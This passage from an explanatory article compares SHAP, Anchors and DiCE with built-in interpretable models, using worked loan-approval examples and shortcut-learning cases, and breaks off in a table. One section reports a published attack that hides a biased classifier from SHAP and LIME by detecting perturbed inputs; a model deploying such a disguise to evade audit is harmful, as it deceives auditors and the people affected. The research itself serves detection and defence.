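# Post-hoc and built-in explanations of classifiers: SHAP, Anchors and DiCE compared with prototype networks and concept bottlenecks

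## Two ways to explain a classifier, and what diagnosis requires

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "horse" and "zebra" or loan applications into "approve" and "reject". Most modern classifiers are built with machine learning. A developer gathers labeled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. The resulting program, usually called a model, can contain millions of these numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why it classified a particular photograph as a horse.

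Research on such questions is called explainable AI or interpretability. Post-hoc methods leave a finished model unchanged and compute an explanation separately. Built-in methods design the model so that it reaches its predictions through parts a person can read. Either kind can be used for diagnosis, which in this field means finding out why a classifier errs, or whether it gets its right answers from the wrong evidence. The term does not refer to medical diagnosis, although some of the best-known cases are medical.

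### Features and decision functions

Features are the facts a classifier receives about an input, such as the income, debt and years of employment in a loan application, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, write a classifier as a function f : X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. This function is the model's decision function. Most classifiers first compute a score, say 0.83 for "horse", and then compare it with a cut-off to choose the label. Explanation methods often work on the score because it can change when the label doesn't. For example, covering the horse's mane might lower the score to 0.60 without changing the label.

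A classifier with three yes/no features can be written out in full as a table of eight rows. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30, so the equivalent table would be too long for anyone to inspect. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability with this problem in mind. A function is interpretable to a given person to the extent that the person, given the same input described in human terms, would arrive at the same output. Interpretability therefore comes in degrees and varies from person to person.

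### Post-hoc and built-in explanations

Many post-hoc methods need no access to a model's internals, so a developer can replace the model and keep the same explanation method. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes the procedure these methods share: sample data, alter it, run the altered inputs through the model, and aggregate the predictions.

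SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), scores each feature's contribution to a prediction, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Anchors, from Ribeiro and colleagues, searches for an if-then rule under which the prediction stays the same with high probability. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) searches for several altered versions of an input that would each receive a different prediction from the original.

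A built-in explanation consists of quantities that the model computes to make its prediction. A model with such an explanation is called inherently interpretable. The simplest case is a short decision tree, where the path through the tree is both the computation and the explanation. Prototype networks and concept bottleneck models apply this idea to neural networks. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with learned reference points, usually tied to pieces of training images, and predicts the class from the similarities. A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that people have named, such as "striped chest", and then predicts the class from those attributes.

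Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe the usual trade-off between post-hoc and built-in explanations. Post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged but may miss the true reasons for its predictions, while built-in explanations are closer to the model's computation but may reduce its accuracy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, denies that accuracy has to suffer and wants inherently interpretable models for all high-stakes decisions.

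The label "inherently interpretable" also needs checking. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words of the input more heavily than others. Researchers treated those weights as a ready-made explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. The border between the two families is also not sharp. *Methods Overview* observes that even the coefficients of logistic regression, a standard example of a readable model, need processing after training before they mean much.

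Post-hoc and built-in explanations can each be local or global. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the rejection of an application. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset or over all inputs. Anchors, DiCE and SHAP all give local explanations, though developers often average SHAP scores over many cases to rank the features for the model as a whole. A prototype network gives both kinds. The resemblances that determined how it classified one image are a local explanation, and its full set of prototypes is a global one.

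### A watermark that predicts the class

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) showed how much this measure can miss. They compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One used an older technique called Fisher vectors, and the other was a deep neural network. Both reached excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse".

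The researchers then computed heat maps of the pixels that contributed most to individual predictions. For the neural network, the important pixels lay on the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector model, they lay in the lower left corner, on a source tag, a previously unnoticed watermark on about a fifth of the horse pictures. To check the heat maps, the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures. The Fisher vector model's "horse" decision weakened markedly, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Test accuracy had not revealed the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection, so relying on the tag produced correct answers there too.

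*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines terms for such faults. Some input features are relevant to solving a task in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, and a model that bases its decisions on such a correlation has learned a shortcut. The correlation may exist in the world, as when waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, or it may come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature. Training does not discourage either kind, since the labels don't indicate which features ought to matter. People decide which features are relevant to the task, and someone who wanted to sort birds by habitat would count the background as relevant and the plumage as spurious.

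The neural network in the horse comparison also used a shortcut. To recognise aeroplanes, it relied partly on the padding at the image borders. The developers had added this padding to make the pictures square, and in aeroplane images it was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the shortcut when they went through heat maps for all twenty categories by hand. They found it only after an algorithm had grouped the heat maps of the whole dataset into clusters. Someone who reads local explanations one at a time can therefore miss a fault that is present in them.

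*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) also describes a version of VGG16, a widely used image network, that uses Chinese-character watermarks to help predict "carton". In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) added watermarks to zebra photographs. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable until more than a quarter of the zebra photographs had one, but aggregated heat maps registered the watermark from about 15 percent.

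A medical case qualifies the complaint about accuracy. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a US National Institutes of Health archive and a smaller GitHub collection. They built it on PubMedCLIP, an existing model that turns medical images into numerical summaries. The classifier scored 88.6 percent on the test set, with sick and healthy cases weighted equally. It classified every archive image correctly but raised a false alarm for 40 percent of the GitHub patients without COVID-19. Explanations of PubMedCLIP showed that it represented COVID-19 images as similar because of text annotations printed on them, and the classifier had inherited this flaw.

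A finer count of errors exposed a problem here, but only because the researchers knew which source each image came from and thought to separate them. They still needed an explanation to trace the problem to the printed text.

### Faithfulness

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while one computes its answers soundly and the other depends on brittle rules of thumb. An explanation can distinguish them only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what the model actually used for its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A heat map that highlighted the horse would have looked plausible for the Fisher vector model but concealed its fault. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness because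 people who find an explanation sensible are comparing it with how they would have solved the task themselves.

Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse several common measures and show that they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures apply to explanations that pick out the important part of an input. Write s(x) for the model's score on the full input x:

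- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(the important part alone). A small drop counts in the explanation's favour.
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the important part). Here a large drop counts in its favour.

Suppose a model gives "horse" a score of 0.9 whenever a picture contains a horse, a watermark or both, and 0.1 otherwise. For a picture that contains both, consider an explanation that singles out the watermark. The watermark alone still yields 0.9, so the explanation gets a perfect score for sufficiency. Removing only the watermark also leaves 0.9, because the horse remains, so the explanation gets no credit for comprehensiveness. Both measurements are correct. The watermark can produce the prediction by itself, which a developer looking for shortcuts would want to know, but this particular prediction would have been the same without it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between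 such measures must depend on the purpose of the explanation and the setting in which people use it.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that most methods probably cannot be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere. They suggest asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

### Actionability, and the people who act

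An explanation is actionable if someone can use it to repair the model, correct a prediction or change an outcome. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. The paper grades research separately on how precisely it specifies an action and on how well anyone has tested that the action helps. Research on recourse uses the word more narrowly, for explanations that tell people what to change to get a better decision, for example that a higher income would get them a loan.

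An explanation can be faithful or actionable without being both. A complete printout of a neural network's multiplications would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it. As an example of the reverse, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had no connection with the model's reasoning. Better user decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful.

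How people can act on an explanation depends on their role. Developers can change the training data or the design and retrain the model, so they need to know about recurring faults. A user who works with the model's predictions, such as a radiologist or a loan officer, generally cannot alter the model but can overrule it in a given case. The person subject to the decision, such as a patient or an applicant, can do neither, but can contest the decision or change their own circumstances. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) describes developers as having strong technical knowledge but weak knowledge of the subject area, users as the opposite, and people subject to decisions as typically short of both. It lists auditors as a separate group, and *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles. The three roles above matter most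 for diagnosis because each has a different remedy.

Dhar and colleagues recommend global explanations for developers, and local ones for users and the people affected. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but local explanations are useful to developers too, since the horse watermark was discovered through heat maps of single pictures.

The three may also want incompatible things. A rejected applicant would like to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender, as Tomsett and colleagues note, may fear that applicants who understand the model will game it. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, observe that companies have commercial reasons to give useful explanations to the professionals who work with their systems, but few to give them to the people affected by the decisions. The law sometimes requires explanations for those people. A US lender that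 turns down an application must send the applicant a notice listing the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring that those reasons accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. Choosing one family of methods over the other does not settle these issues because, as *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, points out, neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets the needs of the person who receives it.

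### A loan model with eight possible applicants

Testing whether an explanation is faithful is easiest when the decision function is fully known. For example, a hypothetical lender's model uses three yes/no features: high income, low debt and long employment. Each feature is "yes" for half of all applicants, and the features are independent. Income and length of employment tend to go together among real applicants, but assuming independence keeps the arithmetic simple. The model approves an application if income is high and at least one of the other two features is "yes".

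| High income | Low debt | Long employment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | reject (Ada) |
| no | yes | yes | reject |
| no | yes | no | reject |
| no | no | yes | reject |
| no | no | no | reject |

Each row covers one eighth of the applicants, and three rows end in approval, so the model approves 3/8 of them. Ada has a high income, high debt and short employment, and the model rejects her.

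Ada's rejection raises a different question for each person involved. The developer wants to know whether the model treats applicants like her as the lender intended. The loan officer has to decide whether to let the rejection stand. Ada wants to know what would get her approved. It matters to her that she might pay off a debt within months, while long employment takes years, but the table doesn't show this difference.

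## How SHAP divides a prediction among input features

The lender's model approves 3/8 of all applicants. If 1 stands for approval and 0 for rejection, its average output is 3/8 and its output for Ada is 0. SHAP explains the difference, −3/8, by dividing it among her three features. A set of scores like this, one per input feature, is called a feature attribution.

### Ada's scores

The rule for working out the shares dates from 1953, when the game theorist Lloyd Shapley considered how players who earn a payoff together should divide it. Suppose the players join one at a time. Each adds something to the payoff on joining, but how much depends on who is already there. A player's Shapley value is the average of these additions over every possible order of joining. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* applies the rule to a model by treating the features as players and the output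 as the payoff:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The value function v(S) holds the features in S at the values they have in the input and averages the model's output over the rest. For Ada it takes eight values:

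| Features held at Ada's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| high income | 3/4 |
| high debt | 1/4 |
| short employment | 1/4 |
| high income, high debt | 1/2 |
| high income, short employment | 1/2 |
| high debt, short employment | 0 |
| all three | 0 |

Among applicants with high debt, for example, the model approves only those who have both a high income and long employment, which is one in four. Adding Ada's features one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, gives these changes in the average output:

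| Order | Income | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, employment | +3/8 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| income, employment, debt | +3/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| debt, income, employment | +1/4 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| debt, employment, income | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| employment, income, debt | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| employment, debt, income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| **Average (SHAP score)** | **+5/24** | **−7/24** | **−7/24** |

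The three scores sum to −9/24, which is the required 0 − 3/8. Ada's high income counted in her favour, and her debt and short employment counted equally against her.

Ada can't tell from her SHAP scores whether paying off her debt would get her approved. It would, because the model approves anyone with high income and low debt. The applicant in the bottom row of the lender's table has low income, high debt and short employment. The same calculation gives −5/24 for income and −2/24 each for debt and employment. All three scores are negative, yet no single change would get this applicant approved. Paying off the debt would still leave a low income, and raising income alone would produce Ada's application, which the model rejects. The scores don't show this because SHAP averages over many hypothetical applicants, while the effect of one change depends on a single row of the table.

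### Why this rule and not another

Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP by three properties that any fair division should have. Local accuracy requires the scores to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature absent from the input. Consistency requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, its score is at least as high in that model.

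Feature attribution methods can easily violate consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes a decision tree that outputs a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. A second tree gives the same outputs, plus 10 whenever the patient has a cough. An older method credits each feature with the change in the average output when the tree checks that feature. For a patient with both symptoms, that method gives cough 40 points in the first tree but only 25 in the second, because the second tree checks cough first. Yet the second tree relies on cough more. SHAP gives cough 30 points in the first tree and 35 in the second.

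*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* presents Shapley values as the only attribution with all three properties. It treats a fourth property, symmetry, which requires that two features with identical contributions get identical scores, as a consequence of consistency. In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg (2025) gives a counterexample in which consistency holds but symmetry fails, then proves the uniqueness claim with symmetry as an added requirement. This correction does not change SHAP's formula.

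Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60-point difference between the patient's risk and the average among the input features. The most common answer was SHAP's equal split. This is evidence of what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, because it concerns what people find natural, but it does not show that SHAP is faithful to the model. The uniqueness theorem does not establish faithfulness either. It determines how to divide the payoff once someone has chosen a value function, but not which value function describes the model.

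### Computing the scores

Ada's scores required eight values of v. A model with 30 features has 2^30 sets of features, more than a billion, and each value is itself an average over many outputs. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, therefore estimates the scores from a sample of sets. For each sampled set, it keeps those features as they are in the input, fills in the others from background data, and runs the model. It then fits a linear equation to the outputs:

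g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M

where zᵢ is 1 if the altered input kept feature i and 0 if it did not. The fit gives a set of k features the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one feature has weight 1/10 and a set of five has weight 1/700. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces φ₀ to equal the average output and the scores to add up exactly. With these weights, the coefficients of the best-fitting equation are the Shapley values. Fitting the equation to all eight of Ada's values gives +5/24, −7/24 and −7/24 again.

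KernelSHAP works with any model because it needs only inputs and outputs, but its scores contain sampling error. Lundberg and colleagues devised TreeSHAP for models made of decision trees, and it avoids sampling sets. A decision tree sends an input down one branch at each split until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. One can compute v(S) by following the input's values at splits on features in S and taking both branches at every other split, weighting each branch by the share of training examples that took it. Repeating this for every set would take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once and records, for each branch, what proportion of the sets of each size would lead there.

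TreeSHAP's running time grows in proportion to TLD² instead of TL2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the maximum number of leaves per tree, D the maximum depth and M the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP's scores contain no sampling error, but they still depend on how the method averages over missing features.

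### Averaging over missing features

There are two main ways to do this averaging. The conditional value function averages over cases that share the known values. If an applicant is known to have short employment, it averages over the incomes of people with short employment. The interventional value function draws the missing features from the whole population, regardless of the known values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent. Ada's case assumed independence, so the choice made no difference.

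Suppose instead that income and employment go together. Each feature is still "yes" for half of the applicants and debt is still independent, but 80 percent of applicants have either both high income and long employment or neither. The model now approves 54/120 of applicants on average, and the two value functions explain Ada's rejection differently:

| Ada's feature | Interventional score | Conditional score |
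|---|---|---|
| High income | +19/120 | +34/120 |
| High debt | −32/120 | −26/120 |
| Short employment | −41/120 | −62/120 |

The score for short employment goes from about −0.34 to about −0.52, even though the model's rule and Ada's data are the same. The score changes because the conditional version also includes the effect of the low income that usually accompanies short employment.

The conditional version can credit a feature that the model ignores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model that outputs its first feature and never uses its second. In the data, the two features are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output exceeds the average by 1/2. The conditional version gives each feature 1/4, because knowing either one is enough to determine the output. The interventional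 version gives 1/2 to the first feature and 0 to the second. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the interventional one as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right definition, and that trying to improve it by estimating the conditional version more closely is a mistake.

The interventional version has a different fault: it can run the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. In the same example, it uses inputs where the first feature is 1 and the second is 0. With real data, it might create a 20-year-old applicant with 15 years in the same job. Training doesn't prepare a model for such inputs, so its outputs for them may not be reliable, but they still affect the scores.

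Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP scores depends on the question. They trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. In a second experiment, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because the model used only some of the genes in groups of correlated genes and the conditional scores spread credit across each group.

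The interventional version is usually better for diagnosing a model, because the developer wants to know what the model does with its inputs. The conditional version can assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and the conditional scores still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. An auditor could use this effect to check whether a model that leaves out a protected attribute, such as race, depends on features correlated with it, although a plain correlation analysis can also find those features.

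Users can make this choice through their software settings without noticing. The original TreeSHAP, which uses branch shares, is meant to estimate the conditional version, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes its estimates as imperfect and dependent on how the trees are built. A later variant uses a background dataset to compute interventional scores, which depend only on the model's inputs and outputs. Two developers who report "SHAP values" for the same prediction may therefore be reporting different quantities.

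### Scores of zero for features that matter

Even with independent features and exact arithmetic, SHAP scores can conflict with another reasonable idea of importance. Joao Marques-Silva and co-authors have published counterexamples since 2023. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, include one that is small enough to check by hand:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
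|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is the last row. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2, so fixing feature 1 alone guarantees the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction when fixed. By this definition, feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

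The average output is 3/4. It becomes 1 if only feature 1 is known, 5/4 if only feature 2 is known, and 1 if both are. Feature 1 therefore adds 1/4 when it comes first and subtracts 1/4 when it comes second, so its average score is 0 even though it is the relevant feature. Feature 2 is irrelevant, but it adds 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its average score is 1/4. This model outputs a quantity rather than a class, but the same paper also gives a classifier with three features in which the only relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant one scores −0.5.

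The proposed correction keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the value function. The new v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the small example, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. For Ada, high debt and short employment together guarantee rejection at any income, so each scores 1/2. Income scores 0, which makes it irrelevant to her rejection by this standard, although ordinary SHAP gave it +5/24.

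Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on eleven datasets. They measured how closely the feature rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top few features. Average agreement ranged from 0 for a neural network that read handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree that classified irises. Low agreement means that the two kinds of score measure different things, but it doesn't show which kind is better. For complex models, the software checks the corrected scores' guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so the guarantee could fail on an input outside the sample.

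One reply to the counterexamples is that SHAP measures something other than relevance, so its scores don't have to match a feature's relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that a useful measure of importance would not give a score of zero to a feature that is decisive for the prediction and the largest score to a feature that plays no part in it. It adds that, according to published accounts of SHAP, features with no influence should receive a score of zero.

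The reply is mathematically correct, because feature 2 does influence the model's output whenever feature 1 is 0, and SHAP averages over those inputs too. Ada's +5/24 also correctly shows that her income made approval more likely than it is for the average applicant. But the critics are right about how people read the scores. A developer who takes zero to mean "the model did not use this feature" will be wrong in the small example, where two opposite effects cancelled out. Diagnosing a model requires knowing whether it used a feature, and a SHAP score of zero does not show that it didn't.

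### Signs that mislead without causal knowledge

A score can also be correct about a model and still give the wrong idea about the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading follows a simple equation:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where "diabetes" is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the others. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. The Shapley values nevertheless give carbohydrates a negative association with the disease, as though a large breakfast protected against it.

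The sign follows from the equation. Suppose the reading is 130. At a carbohydrate intake of 100, the expected reading for a healthy patient is 125, so the carbohydrates explain the result. At an intake of 20, the expected reading is 93 for a healthy patient and 133 for one with diabetes, so diabetes is the more likely explanation. For a given reading, then, a higher carbohydrate intake makes diabetes less likely. Statisticians call this collider bias, which means that two independent causes become associated once we account for their common effect.

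Martin and Haufe propose a causal version of the formula. To measure one feature's contribution, it treats the other features as though someone had set them by hand. This cuts the link from glucose back to its causes, so carbohydrates score zero. The method requires a diagram of what causes what, and they argue that one cannot in general be worked out from data alone.

In interventional SHAP, Janzing and colleagues change the numbers that go into the model, while Martin and Haufe change glucose and carbohydrates in the patient. A good diabetes model should subtract the effect of breakfast from the glucose reading, so a negative score for carbohydrates is faithful to that model. But a doctor might draw a false conclusion about diet from that score, and a developer might mistake a sound correction for a shortcut and remove it.

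In a related example, the missing causal knowledge concerns the decision procedure itself. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit, without looking at her score. SHAP divides the responsibility roughly equally between her gender and her credit. A procedure that checked both facts for every applicant could produce the same decisions, so no method that uses only inputs and outputs could show that the bank never read Alice's score. Urbaniak and colleagues get the right answer by simulating what would have happened under a causal model of the bank's procedure, which an outside auditor may not have.

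### Hiding a biased model from SHAP

To conceal a biased model, a company can exploit the unrealistic inputs that SHAP creates. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this on SHAP and on LIME, an older method that also explains a prediction by running the model on altered versions of the input. The attack combines a biased classifier, a harmless one and a detector that separates real inputs from altered ones. Real people get the biased classifier's decision, but the harmless classifier responds to the altered inputs, so the explanation describes the harmless classifier.

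They tested this on records of criminal defendants, US communities and German loan applicants, using biased classifiers that decided purely by race or, for the loans, by gender. The disguise removed the sensitive feature from first place in SHAP's ranking for 84 percent of the defendants, 100 percent of the communities and 85 percent of the loan applicants. LIME was easier to fool. In the attack on SHAP, the detector sometimes mistook real cases for artificial ones, so the combined model matched the biased classifier's decision on only 91 percent of unseen defendants, 75 percent of communities and 80 percent of loan applicants.

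The attack worked equally well when SHAP's background data was summarised differently, and better when the background was all zeros. Running a second explanation method gave partial protection. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, but some built to fool SHAP also fooled LIME. The attack failed when the detector could not distinguish artificial inputs from real ones, which suggests that explanation methods should create more realistic inputs. The conditional value function is meant to do this, but it is hard to estimate and can credit features that the model never used. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the attacks on both LIME and SHAP.

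## How Anchors finds rules sufficient for a prediction

SHAP gave Ada's high debt and short employment −7/24 each, but a loan officer can't tell from those scores what the model will do with the next applicant who has both. Anchors addresses this by explaining a prediction with an if-then rule, such as "if debt is high and employment is short, reject", and estimating how often the prediction stays the same when the rule holds.

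### Precision and coverage

Ribeiro and colleagues judge a rule by two numbers, both of which depend on a collection of altered versions of the input:

- Precision = the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the original.
- Coverage = the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule.

A rule is an anchor if it holds for the original input and its precision reaches a threshold τ, which they set at 0.95. If several rules qualify, the one with the highest coverage wins, because it applies to the most cases. For Ada, the altered inputs are the lender's eight equally likely kinds of applicant:

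| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 5/8 | 1 |
| high income | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| high debt | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| short employment | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| high income, high debt | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| high income, short employment | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| high debt, short employment | 1 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1/8 |

Only the last two rules reach the precision threshold of 0.95, and "high debt, short employment" has the higher coverage, so it is Ada's anchor. Each precision is 1 minus the average output that SHAP used for the same set of features. SHAP averages the differences between these eight numbers, while Anchors looks for a rule whose precision reaches the threshold. An extra condition can lower precision. For example, adding "high income" to "high debt" lowers precision from 3/4 to 1/2, because the model approves half of the applicants who have both.

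### The search

As with SHAP, there are usually too many sets of features to check them all, and nobody can compute a rule's exact precision for an arbitrary model. Anchors therefore searches a small fraction of the sets and estimates precision from samples.

Anchors uses beam search, starting from the empty rule, which holds for every input. It makes a candidate rule from each condition that is true of the original input and keeps the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision. It then extends each of those by one more condition, and so on. A simpler version that keeps only one candidate per round can't undo a bad early choice. In Ada's case, no rule with one condition passes the threshold, but one rule with two conditions does. A further condition can only reduce coverage, so the algorithm drops the three-condition rule and stops.

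To decide which candidate rules to keep, the algorithm estimates each rule's precision by sampling. Each sample is an altered input that satisfies the rule, and the algorithm checks whether the model repeats its original prediction. A procedure called KL-LUCB maintains a confidence interval for each rule's precision. When searching for a single best rule, it samples from the current leader and the rival with the highest upper limit, so it takes few samples from clearly worse rules such as "high income". It stops once the rival's upper limit is no more than 0.1 above the leader's lower limit. Ada's case needs this tolerance because "high debt" and "short employment" have equal precision, so sampling could never show one to be better.

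Before accepting a rule, the algorithm keeps sampling until the whole confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold. It can then guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the rule's precision is at least 0.95. Ada's rule has no exceptions, but sampling alone can't establish that. A rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 would produce 59 matches in a row almost 5 percent of the time, so the algorithm needs at least about that many samples to accept a rule.

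Ribeiro and colleagues report running times from a few seconds to a few minutes per explanation. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing rules found earlier. The published method aims for the anchor with the highest coverage, but according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default implementation looks for the shortest anchor, on the grounds that short rules tend to cover more.

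### Where the altered inputs come from

For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the features named in the rule and copy the others from a randomly chosen row of real data. This choice matters when features are correlated, as in the earlier population where 80 percent of applicants have either both high income and long employment or neither. If the sampler gives random applicants short employment, half of them have a high income, and the precision of "short employment" is 0.75. Among applicants who really have short employment, only a fifth have a high income, and the precision is 0.90. At a precision threshold of 0.85, sampling only from these applicants would make "short employment" an anchor by itself, and the rule would leave out the debt that Ada could pay off to get approved. SHAP's interventional and conditional scores differ for the same reason.

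Anchors first has to cut numeric features into ranges, which the Alan Turing Institute warns can create arbitrary thresholds. For example, one anchor for a model of LendingClub loans predicts a bad loan whenever the applicant's credit score is 649 or less, but the 649 may come from the ranges rather than the model.

For text, the sampler replaces the words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. For images, it divides the picture into patches and covers those outside the rule with another picture. Some results are unlike anything the model is likely to receive. For a system that answers questions about photographs, the sampler produced the question "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?", and the pictures behind an anchor for "beagle" included a dog's face underwater or in the sky. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that image anchors gave some insight but don't support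 comparisons between images. *GANchors* (2019) proposes generating more realistic images, so that a rule's precision is measured on inputs like those the model was trained on.

### Rules that hold without exception

An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the prediction when fixed, and that loses this guarantee if any feature is removed. Marques-Silva and his co-authors use these minimal sets to define whether a feature is relevant. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) introduced abductive explanations to machine learning.

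The usual algorithm works in the opposite direction to Anchors, starting with all the features fixed and trying to release them one at a time. After each release, a logic solver looks for any input that satisfies the remaining conditions but gets a different prediction. If there is none, the feature stays free. For Ada, releasing income cannot change the prediction, but releasing debt or employment as well would allow an approval, so the algorithm ends with "high debt, short employment". The solver needs the model expressed as a logical formula, whereas Anchors needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

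The same three researchers used the solver to check anchors in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019). They trained boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on five datasets. For every distinct case, they asked whether any possible input satisfied the anchor but received a different prediction. They then repaired the faulty rules and shortened valid ones where possible.

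| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | Average conditions in an anchor | Average after repair or shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
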